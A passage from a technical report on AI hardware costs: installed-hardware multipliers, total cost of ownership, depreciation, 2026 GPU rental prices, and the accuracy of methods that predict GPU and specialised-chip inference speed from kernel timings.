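These figures exclude buildings, maintenance and data-centre staff. The percentages are also rough. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the network took 19% of the hardware cost of every cluster, and they calculated the server share by comparing the prices of three NVIDIA servers with the prices of the chips inside them. Pilz and colleagues later applied the resulting multipliers, 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the network, to AI supercomputers. With both multipliers, a $26,000 chip becomes $52,000 of installed hardware. Epoch AI cites another estimate, in which an eight-GPU H100 server sells for 38% more than its GPUs, or about $36,000 per chip.

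Using a multiplier also assumes that the cost of other equipment rises in proportion to the chip's price. That may be reasonable for two NVIDIA chips, but less so for a $4,100 TPU v6e and a $26,000 H100. If each needs $10,000 of other equipment, the totals are $14,100 and $36,000, and the v6e's price-performance advantage falls from 5.9 times to 2.4 times, even before adding any margin for Google. If the TPU needs only $5,000 of other equipment, the advantage is 3.7 times.

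Network costs also vary with the buyer. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) found in *AI Value Capture* that a "neocloud", a smaller company that specialises in renting out GPUs, may pay 94% more for its network than one of the largest cloud companies. This raises the capital cost of a comparable cluster by only 10%, which implies that the network is about 11% of the larger company's capital cost, less than Cottier and colleagues assumed.

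Company spending provides a check on these sums. For five American companies, Dean divided estimates of their 2024 spending on AI servers by his own estimates of the computing power each had gained. He then projected the same ratio for 2025.

| Company | 2024 server spending | H100-equivalents gained | Spending per H100-equivalent, 2024 | Projected for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $32 billion | 800,000 | $39,000 | $23,000 |
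| Amazon | $26 billion | 700,000 | $37,000 | $22,000 |
| Google | $22 billion | 1,000,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 |
| Meta | $20 billion | 550,000 | $36,000 | $22,000 |
| xAI | $7 billion | 200,000 | $37,000 | $23,000 |

Dean attributes Google's low figure to its TPUs. Microsoft, which bought almost only NVIDIA chips, paid 1.8 times as much for the same computing power. This gap is far smaller than the 5.9-fold gap between the v6e and the H100, partly because server spending covers more than the chip and partly because Google bought few v6es in 2024. Dean expected the gap between the two companies to shrink to 15% in 2025. All these ratios depend on his estimates of how many chips each company received, since none of the companies publishes full numbers.

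The five companies together spent about $33,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024. Dean estimates a total cost of ownership of $40,000 for that year, falling to $15,000 in 2027.

### Total cost of ownership

Total cost of ownership is the fairest basis for comparing chips from different designers, but it also depends on who owns the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* separates the internal cost, which is the hourly cost to a company that designs and operates its own chips, from the external cost, which is the hourly cost to a customer and includes the vendor's margin. NVIDIA's chips have only an external cost, because NVIDIA does not run them as a service.

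Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's cost of owning a TPUv7 is about 44% below that of a GB200. An outside customer who rents the TPU saves up to about 30%. The TPU's peak throughput is roughly 10% lower than the GB200's.

| Cost basis | TPUv7 cost as a share of GB200 cost | Peak throughput per dollar (GB200 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chip prices | 32% | 2.8 |
| Total cost of ownership, Google | 56% | 1.6 |
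| Total cost of ownership, outside customer | 70% | 1.3 |

So a forecaster who used chip prices would estimate the TPU's advantage at 180%, while an outside customer would get an advantage of about 30%. Both companies need buildings and electricity, and the TPU's lower price doesn't reduce those costs.

The hourly figures vary just as much. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Google's own cost at $1.03 per TPUv7-hour. With the TPUv7 at that cost, it produced 76.7% more tokens per dollar than a B200 in one of the paper's tests. At the cost to a customer who buys TPUs, it produced 50.4% more, which implies that the customer's cost is about $1.21 an hour. Patel and colleagues had earlier estimated that Anthropic pays $1.60 an hour to rent the same chip from Google.

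Cost differences of this size can outweigh large differences in throughput. Patel and colleagues calculate that, in training, a TPUv7 at 15% utilisation gives Google as much useful arithmetic per dollar as a GB300 at 30%. Anthropic pays more for the TPUv7, so it would need 19% utilisation to match the GB300. SemiAnalysis sells the cost model behind these estimates, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

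### Depreciation and rent

To convert a purchase price into an hourly cost, an analyst has to assume how long the chip will be useful. Straight-line depreciation spreads the price evenly over that period. An H100 that costs $50,000 installed works out to $1.90 an hour over three years or $0.95 over six, before electricity and staff. Epoch AI considers anything from three to six years likely for an NVIDIA chip, and Patel and colleagues use four to five for a GPU cluster.

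Cottier and colleagues used a different method. A chip loses value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money, so they reduced its value at the rate at which price-performance was improving. They took this rate as 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38. A chip then loses 28% of its remaining value each year:

value after *t* years = purchase price × 10^(−0.14*t*).

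Under this method, a training run costs less on older hardware. A hundred-day run on the $10 billion cluster from the earlier example uses up about $850 million of the cluster's value if the chips are new, but only about $440 million if they are two years old. The method links the two halves of a forecast, because faster progress in new chips makes existing ones depreciate faster.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's training hardware cost $800 million to acquire and that the training run cost $40 million in depreciation and energy.

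The rental price of a chip covers depreciation, power, staff, financing and the owner's profit. When Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training runs from cloud rental prices, their estimates were on average about twice those for owned hardware. Both sets of estimates grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year for rented hardware and 2.4-fold for owned. Up to 2023, rental prices were therefore a reasonable guide to the trend in training costs, but not to what a particular developer had paid.

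The rental price of a chip also depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that rate, from an index of completed deals in mid-October, with a median advertised rate of $3.53. The earlier example of 200,000 H100s running for a hundred days takes 480 million chip-hours, which would cost about $1.3 billion at the first rate and $1.7 billion at the second.

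| Way of costing the run | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buy the chips alone at $26,000 each | $5.2 billion |
| Buy installed hardware at $50,000 per chip | $10 billion |
| Depreciate installed hardware over six years | $0.46 billion |
| Depreciate installed hardware over three years | $0.91 billion |
| Rent at $2.74 an hour | $1.3 billion |
| Rent at $3.53 an hour | $1.7 billion |

The chips and the number of operations are the same in every row. A forecaster who starts from a company's capital budget needs the installed price, while one who starts from what a developer will spend on a single run needs depreciation plus running costs, or the rent if the developer rents the chips.

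### Scarcity, margins and the rents of 2026

When chips are scarce, sellers can charge more for the same hardware. At a production cost of $6,400, a 75% margin gives a price of $25,600 and an 80% margin gives $32,000. The extra five percentage points of margin raise the price by a quarter and cut performance per dollar by a fifth. Epoch AI's figure for the price of an H100 is 13% lower in 2025 than in 2023, when buyers reported widespread shortages.

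Rents have moved further. Nishball and colleagues report that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 40% from its low in October 2025 to May 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives figures from the data company Silicon Data for January and August. For September and October, Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists the neocloud Nebius's prices before and after an increase on 1 October. The November figure is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

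| 2026 | Measure | H100, per hour | B200, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Silicon Data | just under $2 | just under $5 |
| August | Silicon Data | close to $3 | $5.50–5.80 |
| September | Nebius list price | $3.85 | $7.15 |
| October | Nebius list price | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| November | EconoTimes, implied price | – | $9.52 |

The sources agree that rents rose but differ on how much. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from Ornn, found that rents since January had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Silicon Data's figures show a larger rise for the H100 by August and a much smaller one for the B200. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the November price suggests that B200 rents rose sharply after the summer.

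When the rent for an H100 rises from $2 to $3 an hour, the renter gets a third less computation per dollar. Price-performance based on 2026 rents could therefore fall while price-performance based on purchase prices stayed flat or rose. The two measures also give different gains between chip generations. At Nebius's October prices, a B200 costs 1.9 times as much to rent as an H100 and has about 2.3 times the peak throughput, a gain of 20% per dollar. Using purchase prices, Epoch AI puts the gain for the closely related GB200 at 76%.

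High rents also complicate depreciation. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for the chips it tracked were 9% to 143% above what straight-line depreciation over six years would imply. If old chips keep renting for this much, owners can justify depreciating them over more years, which lowers the owners' hourly cost even as their customers pay more. It is unknown whether rents will stay this high once supply catches up.

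Memory also became scarce. Nishball and colleagues report a sixfold rise in memory prices in the year to May 2026, and Nebius raised its charge for one type of server memory by about 41% in October. AI chips use a more expensive kind, high-bandwidth memory, whose price may not have risen as fast. The effect of any increase on a chip's price depends heavily on NVIDIA's margin. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which costs about $4,300 at Epoch AI's assumed $15 per gigabyte. If that cost doubled and NVIDIA passed on only the extra cost, the chip's price of about $43,000 would rise by 10%. If NVIDIA kept a 75% margin on the memory, the price would rise by $17,300, or 40%.

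According to Nishball and colleagues, NVIDIA and TSMC had not raised their own prices much up to May 2026, but they thought both could. To show how much room there was for increases, they calculated two possible rents for NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin. The lower, $4.92 per GPU-hour, would earn a neocloud 15.6% a year on its investment over five years. The higher, $12.25, is the most a customer would pay before preferring a GB300, because it matches the GB300's rent of about $0.70 an hour per petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) of 8-bit throughput. A developer would get about 2.5 times as much peak computation per dollar from Rubin as from a GB300 at the lower rent, and the same amount at the higher one.

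## Predicting a new GPU's speed from kernels profiled on older ones

Price-performance depends on throughput as well as price, and a specification sheet gives only peak throughput. Buyers learn a new GPU's peak arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth when NVIDIA announces it, but they may wait a long time to run anything on it. Lead times for the H100 once reached 52 weeks. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to predict how fast a real model will run on a GPU they don't have.

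One option is to simulate the chip cycle by cycle. This is slow, and the simulator needs updating for every new architecture, using details that manufacturers often keep secret. Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan (2024), in *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference*, note that the most popular GPU simulator can take 18 hours to process one batch of images with ResNet-50, a model far smaller than today's language models.

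A faster option starts from kernels, the single operations that a chip runs, such as one matrix multiplication. A language model runs thousands of kernels but only a few kinds, so engineers can time each kind on GPUs they own and work out how far it falls short of the hardware's limits. The method's accuracy depends on the assumption that each kind will fall short by a similar amount on the new GPU.

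### From a list of kernels to a predicted time

Yao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KernelSight-LM*, describe a simulator that applies this method to language-model inference. It works as follows:

1. List the kernels in one step of the model. Most of the time goes to matrix multiplications and to attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. For each kernel, count the FLOP and the bytes it moves to and from memory.
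2. Time each kind of kernel on the available GPUs, over a wide range of sizes.
3. Compute each kernel's roofline time on the same GPUs, which is the shortest time the hardware allows.
4. Divide the measured time by the roofline time. The result is the efficiency factor. A factor of 1 is ideal, and 1.3 means that the kernel takes 30% longer than the hardware requires.
5. Fit a statistical model that predicts the efficiency factor from the kernel's properties.
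6. Put the new GPU's specifications into the roofline formula and multiply the result by the predicted efficiency factor.
7. Add up the kernels, then add the time for communication between GPUs and for work on the host computer.

The formula for a single kernel is

kernel time = max(roofline time × *η*, launch time),

roofline time = max(*u* × FLOP / peak FLOP/s, bytes moved / memory bandwidth),

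where *η* is the efficiency factor and the launch time is the fixed minimum for starting any kernel. The roofline time is the larger of two numbers because a GPU can do arithmetic and fetch data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines when the kernel finishes.

The remaining term, *u*, corrects for wave quantisation. A GPU contains many identical processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and the H100 has 132 of them. Software cuts a kernel into blocks and hands them out to the units. If there are 132 blocks of equal size, they finish together in one wave. If there are 133, the last block needs a second wave, during which 131 units sit idle, and the kernel takes almost twice as long. The correction is

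*u* = number of waves × number of units / number of blocks,

which is 2 × 132 / 133, or 1.98, in this case. With 1,330 blocks, the kernel needs 11 waves and *u* is only 1.09, so the effect matters most for small kernels.

The fifth step replaces raw sizes with ratios, such as the number of operations per byte compared with what the GPU can sustain, the number of waves, and the share of the data that fits in the chip's cache. Three full waves means much the same on different GPUs, even though a matrix that fills one may leave another half empty. Yao and colleagues also keep the statistical models simple, because they have data from only three GPUs, too few for a complicated model to learn how GPUs differ.

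When several GPUs share a model, they have to combine partial results twice in every layer. For *P* GPUs connected in a ring, this takes

start-up time + 2(*P* − 1)/*P* × message size / link bandwidth.

The host computer schedules requests and launches kernels, mostly while the GPU is busy. If the host needs 5 ms for each step and the GPU needs 3 ms, the step takes at least 5 ms, and a faster GPU would not shorten it.

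### A worked example

A GB200 has roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s of compute and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. To generate one token for one user with a model of 8 billion 16-bit parameters, the chip reads every parameter once and does about two FLOP with each.

- Memory traffic: 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB. At 8 TB/s, this takes 2 ms.
- Arithmetic: 8 billion × 2 = 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP. At 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, this takes 0.008 ms.

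The step takes at least 2 ms, and the arithmetic units are busy for 0.4% of that time. Doubling their speed would not shorten the step. The usual remedy is serving many users in one batch, because the chip can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them. The amount of arithmetic grows with the batch, while the memory traffic for the parameters stays the same.

| Batch size | Arithmetic | Reading parameters | Roofline time | With double the FLOP/s | With double the bandwidth |
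|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms | 1 ms |
| 64 | 0.5 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms | 1 ms |
| 250 | 2 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| 375 | 3 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| 500 | 4 ms | 2 ms | 4 ms | 2 ms | 4 ms |

Extra FLOP/s start to help at a batch of about 250, and the full doubling pays off only from 500.

The table leaves out attention. To generate a token, the model also reads a stored record of the conversation, called the KV cache. Each user has a separate cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the amount read per user. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Llama-3.1-8B needs at least 50 GB for its parameters and the caches of 64 requests, each 4,096 tokens long. The parameters take up 16 GB of this, which leaves about 0.13 MB of cache per token. For 500 users with 1,000 tokens each, the chip has to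 read 65 GB of cache at every step, which takes about 8 ms. The whole step then takes 12 ms, and doubling the FLOP/s only cuts it to 10 ms. In long conversations, memory bandwidth therefore limits speed at any batch size, and bandwidth per dollar has grown much more slowly than arithmetic per dollar.

### Tests on unfamiliar GPUs

Earlier methods tried to learn a kernel's running time directly. Habitat uses a neural network to predict the time of a matrix multiplication from its dimensions and the GPU's specifications. For simpler kernels, Habitat measures the time on one GPU and scales it to another. Another method fits a straight line relating running time to FLOP, then uses memory bandwidth to extend the line to a new GPU.

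Lee and colleagues found that both methods made large errors outside their training data. The published version of Habitat was trained on GPUs from the V100's generation and earlier, and its error reached 127% on the A100. Larger neural networks didn't solve the problem. Every network they tried was wrong by more than 70% on average for matrices larger than those in the training data. Nothing in these networks prevents them from predicting times that the hardware cannot achieve.

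Their own system, NeuSight, predicts only what share of the roofline speed a kernel will reach:

utilisation = *α* − *β* / number of waves.

A neural network sets *α* and *β*, both limited to between 0 and 1, so the predicted speed can never exceed the hardware's limit. NeuSight's training data came from five NVIDIA GPUs released between 2016 and 2020. The tests also included the H100, the L4 and a version of the A100 with more memory, and used language models of up to 5.3 billion parameters. NeuSight's mean absolute percentage error (the average size of the errors, each as a percentage of the measured time) was 8.9%, compared with 140% for Habitat and 60.8% for the straight-line method. On the three new GPUs alone, NeuSight's error averaged 8.1% and never exceeded 28.2%.

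A plain roofline model, with no learning, was wrong by about 32%. It beat both older methods, so much of NeuSight's ability to extrapolate comes from the hardware limits rather than the neural network.

This test's main weakness is that Lee and colleagues took nearly all their measurements in 32-bit arithmetic, while developers now train and run large models mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit formats on tensor cores. When the researchers tested 16-bit matrix multiplication on the H100's tensor cores, the error was 13%.

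In a more current test, Yao and colleagues fitted KernelSight-LM's efficiency factors on the A100, H200 and L40S, then predicted the speed of the GB200, which belongs to a later generation. For comparison, they also made predictions with NeuSight's efficiency formula, using the same roofline and training data. They then timed kernels on the GB200 itself and repeated the predictions.

| Kernel | NeuSight's formula | KernelSight-LM, no GB200 timings | KernelSight-LM, with GB200 timings |
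|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 13.4% | 12.8% | 2.6% |
| Output layer | 7.8% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| Attention, reading the prompt | 37.1% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Attention, generating tokens | 26.3% | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Normalisation | 15.9% | 13.1% | 2.7% |
| Activation function | 21.1% | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Position encoding | 36.7% | 18.0% | 3.8% |
| Writing to the KV cache | 18.0% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
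| Mean | 22.0% | 12.1% | 3.8% |

The mean in the last column also includes a ninth kernel, with an error of 0.9%.

*PIPEWEAVE* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) models each processing unit as a set of separate circuits for matrix multiplication, ordinary arithmetic, special functions such as exponentials, and moving data. PipeWeave computes how long each circuit would need if it were the only bottleneck, and a small neural network estimates how much the circuits slow one another down. Trained on data from six GPUs, PipeWeave had a mean error of 11.4% per kernel on five others.

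Two of those five GPUs, the H100 and H200, were similar to one in PipeWeave's training data, the H800, which is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Zhang and colleagues list the same number of processing units, clock speed and memory bandwidth for the H800 and H100, and the H200 differs mainly in its memory. Only one of the five, the RTX PRO 6000, had an architecture missing from the training data. PipeWeave's errors were 9% and 11% in two tests that ran a complete language model on a pair of RTX PRO 6000s, so the method did carry over to a new generation in that case.

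The other two systems of 2026 need access to related hardware. *TILESIGHT* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the parts of a kernel overlap in time and how often its data will be in the cache, without machine learning. Its mean error was 12.4% over four GPUs, but it needed a few minutes of tests on each GPU first to measure the true bandwidths and delays. Wang and colleagues' ForeSight measures a kernel on one GPU and predicts its time on another of the same architecture. It reuses the delays that depend only on the design of the processing units, and recalculates those that come from queues for shared parts such as memory. Its error was 8.3% across nine GPUs. ForeSight is useful for choosing between variants of one architecture, but not for predicting a kernel's speed on the next architecture.

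*WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) predicts the speed of a whole model from published specifications, without profiling kernels. It was tested on 42 language models and eight GPUs, leaving each GPU out of the training data in turn. One of its inputs is the model's size divided by memory bandwidth, the same quantity as the 2 ms in the worked example. When the GPUs served users, half of its predictions of the time between tokens were within 8.5% of the measured value. However, this test lets data from newer GPUs help predict older ones, while a forecaster only has data from older GPUs. WattGPU also uses decision trees, which cannot predict values far outside the range in their training data, a drawback when the new GPU is faster than every earlier one.

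### Why published errors differ so much

Three groups have tested NeuSight against their own systems. They found far larger errors than Lee and colleagues did.

| Who tested NeuSight | Test | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 32-bit operations, eight GPUs | 8.9% |
| Yao and colleagues | NeuSight's formula only, GB200 | 22.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kernels from current serving software, five unseen GPUs | 45.1% |
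| Wang and colleagues | 16-bit and 8-bit kernels from current serving software, nine GPUs | 311% |

Part of the increase occurs because NeuSight treats a model as a series of standard operations, while current software fuses several operations into one kernel to avoid moving intermediate results through memory. Another part may come from the testers, who knew their own systems better than they knew NeuSight and had more reason to make them work well.

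PipeWeave's error also rose, to 31.7%, when Wang and colleagues tested it, but Habitat's fell to 14.1%. They used only the part of Habitat that scales measured times, and mostly applied it to small changes to the GPU on which the kernel had been measured. Habitat's error rose to 47.4% when they scaled times from the H20 to one version of the H100, which has a very different balance of arithmetic and memory.

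These systems therefore have an error of about 10% when their developers test them on kernels the developers chose. A forecaster who applies one to a new GPU and new software should allow for an error several times as large.

### What the averages leave out

The average errors in the GB200 test, 22.0% for NeuSight's formula and 12.1% for KernelSight-LM, give every kind of kernel equal weight, but a model spends most of its time on matrix multiplication. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model on four A100s spent 73% of its time on matrix multiplication when reading prompts and 65% when generating tokens. Weighting the errors by the shares of time in that example lowers the formula's error to about 16% and leaves KernelSight-LM's at 12–13%, so most of KernelSight-LM's advantage is in kernels that take up little of the time.

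Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a method predicts 10% too little time for matrix multiplication, which takes 70% of a run, and 35% too much for attention, which takes 20%. Each error is 7% of the total, so together they leave the predicted total unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found such a case, where NeuSight's error for a complete run was only 0.5%, although its errors for single kernels averaged more than 40%. Such a prediction will fail once the mix of kernels changes, for example when users send longer prompts.

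Yao and colleagues also compared complete simulated runs with real ones, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on one to four GB200s.

| | Median error, no GB200 timings | 99th percentile | Median error, with GB200 timings | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 15% | 81% | 14% | 81% |
| Time per later token | 12% | 36% | 6% | 27% |

The predicted time to the first token was off by at least 81% for one request in a hundred, and by 149% at worst. The largest errors were for prompts of 19,000 to 23,000 tokens, where attention takes a large share of the time. Timing kernels on the GB200 cut the average error per kernel by two thirds but hardly reduced these errors.

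Queues increase prediction errors. In one test, requests arrived about 20% faster than the server could handle them. A 13% error in each step became a 74% error in the time to the first token, because every request also had to wait for those ahead of it.

Cost depends more on throughput, which KernelSight-LM predicted much better, with a median error of 3%. But that figure includes many cases that are easy to predict, because the output of a server that handles requests as fast as they arrive depends on how many arrive and hardly on the GPU. Errors were below 1% in lightly loaded tests and rose to 8% when the server was saturated. A GPU's owner pays the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so tokens are cheapest near saturation, and 8% is the better guide to the error in a cost forecast. Yao and colleagues point out that services with strict limits on delay usually run at 60–80% of capacity,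 but the operators of those services still need to know that capacity.

A more basic difficulty is that the method transfers worst between GPUs for attention, where the roofline is also least accurate. The efficiency factor for attention is 3 to 3.5 and varies between GPUs by a factor of up to 3.8. For matrix multiplication, it is about 1.3 and varies by a factor of only 1.3.

Attention was further from its roofline on the GB200 than on the older GPUs, partly because the serving software ran a different attention kernel there. KernelSight-LM reduced its error for attention during token generation to 9.3% only by using timings of the kernels that the serving software actually runs. A forecaster would not know which kernels those will be before a GPU's release, so their error would probably be higher. Yao and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions for attention require at least one measurement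 on each new architecture.

The efficiency factor also changes over time because it depends on the software as well as the chip. Zhang and colleagues used PipeWeave to find cases where a widely used kernel ran unusually slowly, then tried other settings. This made the kernel 61% faster on the A40 but only 3% faster on the H800, where it was already close to its best. Wang and colleagues found an attention kernel on the H20 that divided its work into 128 parts for 78 processing units, so 50 units had twice as much to do as the other 28. Dividing the work more evenly made the kernel 11% faster. New GPUs usually get faster through software changes like these after release, so a factor measured at launch may understate the efficiency owners get a year later.

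### From a few GPUs to 100,000

Almost all of this evidence comes from inference on at most eight GPUs. The largest test, by Mo and colleagues, used up to 32 GPUs and had an error of 13.5% for complete serving runs, with longer runs weighted more heavily. Frontier developers train on clusters thousands of times larger.

Training should be easier to predict in one respect, because it processes many tokens at once and so spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications, whose efficiency factor transfers best. NeuSight's error for training on a single GPU was 7.3%, slightly lower than for inference, although on AMD's GPUs it was 15.7%. Lee and colleagues also trained two small models on servers with four A100s or four H100s. They tried three ways of dividing the work, one at a time, whereas large runs combine all three. The error averaged 7.7%.

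The researchers then used NeuSight to forecast how long one training iteration of GPT-3 would take on up to 3,840 servers, each with eight H100s. Each server processes the same amount of data regardless of the number of servers.

| Servers | GPUs | Predicted time per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 1.8 s |
| 384 | 3,072 | 12.0 s |
| 3,840 | 30,720 | 12.6 s |

In the largest cluster, 88% of the predicted time is extra time for communication between servers. A 10% error in the predicted kernel times would change the total by only about 1%, so the forecast depends mostly on the network formula. The predicted time hardly rises between 384 and 3,840 servers because the formula's term 2(*P* − 1)/*P* is already close to 2 for a few hundred servers and can't exceed it. Lee and colleagues could not test the forecast on a real cluster. It implies a lower efficiency than real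 runs achieve, probably because they assumed a fairly slow network and gave each server very little data per iteration.

The formula leaves out other losses that occur in real clusters. All the chips usually have to finish a step before any of them can start the next, so each step takes as long as the slowest chip. If the chips' times vary independently around the average with a standard deviation of 1%, the slowest of four chips will typically be 1% behind the average, but the slowest of 100,000 will be more than 4% behind. Congested links and failed chips add to the delay, and a test on four GPUs in one server is unlikely to reveal either.

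Meta's training of Llama 3.1 suggests how large these losses are. The run reached about 40% utilisation on H100s. An efficiency factor of 1.3 means that matrix multiplication runs at about 77% of peak speed. At those rates, matrix multiplication takes only about half of training time, and the rest goes to other kernels, communication and waiting.

If a new chip has 2.3 times the peak throughput but does not shorten the other half, training becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. This is close to the gain of 1.1 to 1.3 times per chip in the Beam run on B300s, although the agreement may be partly luck. A kernel study could therefore be right about matrix multiplication and still greatly overestimate the speedup of a training run. Forecasters can use kernel timings to estimate how much faster the arithmetic will get, but they need measurements from large clusters to estimate the other losses.

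### From predicted time to throughput per dollar

For inference, the conversion from time to cost is

tokens per dollar = batch size × 3,600 / (step time in seconds × cost per hour).

The table below applies it to the 8-billion-parameter model from the worked example, with 64 users and 1,000 tokens of conversation each. It uses an efficiency factor of 1.3 for the parameters and 3.25 for attention, and leaves out small kernels and host overhead. The rents are Nebius's list prices for October 2026. The B200 has the same 8 TB/s of bandwidth as the GB200.

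| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and multiplying parameters | 6.2 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Attention | 8.1 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Total per step | 14.3 ms | 6.0 ms |
| Tokens per second | 4,500 | 10,700 |
| Rent per hour | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| Tokens per dollar | 3.6 million | 4.5 million |

The B200 produces about 26% more tokens per dollar than the H100. A plain roofline, with both efficiency factors set to 1, would roughly double the B200's estimated output, to 21,000 tokens a second. It would overstate the H100's output in the same proportion, so the B200's advantage would still be 26%. An efficiency factor that is wrong by the same proportion on both chips therefore distorts each chip's estimated price-performance but not the estimated gain from one generation to the next.

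A factor that differs between the chips distorts the gain. If the factor for attention on the B200 were 5 instead of 3.25, each step would take 7.8 ms, and the B200 would produce about 3.5 million tokens per dollar, slightly fewer than the H100. The difference between 3.25 and 5 is well within the range that Yao and colleagues found between GPUs, so specifications alone would not be enough to predict reliably which chip offers better value for this workload.

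Errors in predicted power matter much less than errors in predicted speed. WattGPU's median error in predicting the power of unfamiliar GPUs was at most 13.5% when the GPUs were serving users. If energy makes up 9% of the cost, as Cottier and colleagues estimated for training runs, an error of that size changes the total cost by about 1%.

Chip designers can use the same calculation to decide what to build. Wang and colleagues varied the number of processing units, the cache size and the number of memory stacks in NVIDIA's H20, which gave 180 possible chips. For each chip, ForeSight predicted the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model, and a separate model estimated the production cost from the chip's area and amount of memory.

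The best design had 104 processing units instead of the H20's 78, a sixth of the cache and four memory stacks instead of six. Its predicted throughput was 1.33 times the H20's at 0.747 times the cost, or 1.78 times the throughput per dollar. Extra processing units helped unevenly, partly because of wave quantisation. Going from 64 units to 72 raised throughput by only 1–2%, while going from 126 to 128 raised it by 20%.

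The predicted gain of 78% is much larger than ForeSight's typical error, so the design would probably beat the H20 on this workload. The exact figure is less certain because nobody has built the chip. When Wang and colleagues tested ForeSight on complete runs of the same workload, its error was only 2%, but they used an H20 with some of its units switched off, never a chip with more than 78 units. The calculation also uses production cost, not price. If NVIDIA sold the new chip for as much as the H20, buyers would get 33% more throughput per dollar, and NVIDIA would keep the savings on production.

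## Estimates for specialised chips and chips not yet built

Kernel timings from one NVIDIA GPU help predict the speed of the next because both chips run kernels in much the same way, one after another. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium chips can run several operations at once, so the times of single operations don't add up to the time of a complete run. Operations can't be timed at all on a chip that exists only as a design.

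### Why GPU methods fail on other chips

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems*, used three kinds of GPU method to predict how long language models take to run on specialised chips. All three divide a model into pieces, time each piece and add up the times. A positive error in the table means the predicted time was too long.

| Prompt and output length | Sum of kernels | Sum of operators | Sum of layers |
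|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens each | +81% | −64% | +22% |
| 1,024 tokens each | +493% | −61% | −43% |
| 2,048 tokens each | +446% | −57% | −11% |

Much of the difficulty in estimating performance on specialised chips comes from the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. A GPU uses the same processing units for matrix multiplication and for everything else, so its compiler can do little more than merge neighbouring operations. A TPU has separate circuits for matrix multiplication and for simpler arithmetic, and its compiler can run both at the same time. Park and colleagues tested this with a matrix multiplication followed by one simple operation. On the specialised chips, the pair took barely longer than the matrix multiplication alone, while on GPUs the second operation added noticeable time. A language model has hundreds of operations, and the compiler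 may arrange them differently in a complete model than in a test of one piece.

A simulator could in principle work out these overlaps, but manufacturers don't publish enough detail. For the Inferentia2 and the TPU v4, v5e and v6e, they disclose the size of the matrix-multiplication circuits but not the exact timing of the memory or how data travels across the chip. Park and colleagues simulated the Inferentia2 using estimates for the missing values. The error was 7.6% for matrix multiplication but reached 232–323% for simpler operations.

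These chips also need a separately compiled program for each input size. Operators therefore choose a few sizes, called buckets, and pad each input to the smallest bucket that fits it, so running time rises in steps. On four TPU v6e chips, a 4,096-token prompt took 71 ms to process, and a prompt one token longer took 171 ms. Drawing a smooth line between measurements misses this jump.

### Timing complete runs

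Park and colleagues' own system, LENS, needs no information about the chip's internals or its compiler. It times two complete runs in each bucket, with the same prompt length but different numbers of output tokens, *L*₁ and *L*₂. If the runs take *T*₁ and *T*₂, then

time per token = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) / (*L*₂ − *L*₁),

time to first token = *T*₁ − *L*₁ × time per token.

Suppose that in the 1,024-token bucket, a run with 100 output tokens takes 0.55 seconds and a run with 500 takes 2.55 seconds. Each output token therefore takes 5 ms, and processing the prompt takes 50 ms. For a request with a 1,000-token prompt and 200 output tokens, LENS uses this bucket for the first 24 output tokens. After that the conversation no longer fits, so LENS uses the 2,048-token bucket for the other 176. If each token takes 6 ms there, the predicted total is 50 + 24 × 5 + 176 × 6 ms, or about 1.23 seconds.

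The researchers tested LENS on the Inferentia2 and the three TPU generations, using models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Over 248 cases, the mean error was 2.15% and the largest was 11.5%. In a separate comparison, the largest error was more than 200% for a simulator that adds up operator times and more than 70% for MaverIQ, which fits one straight line to all lengths. The mean error in that comparison was 33% for MaverIQ and 5.3% for LENS.

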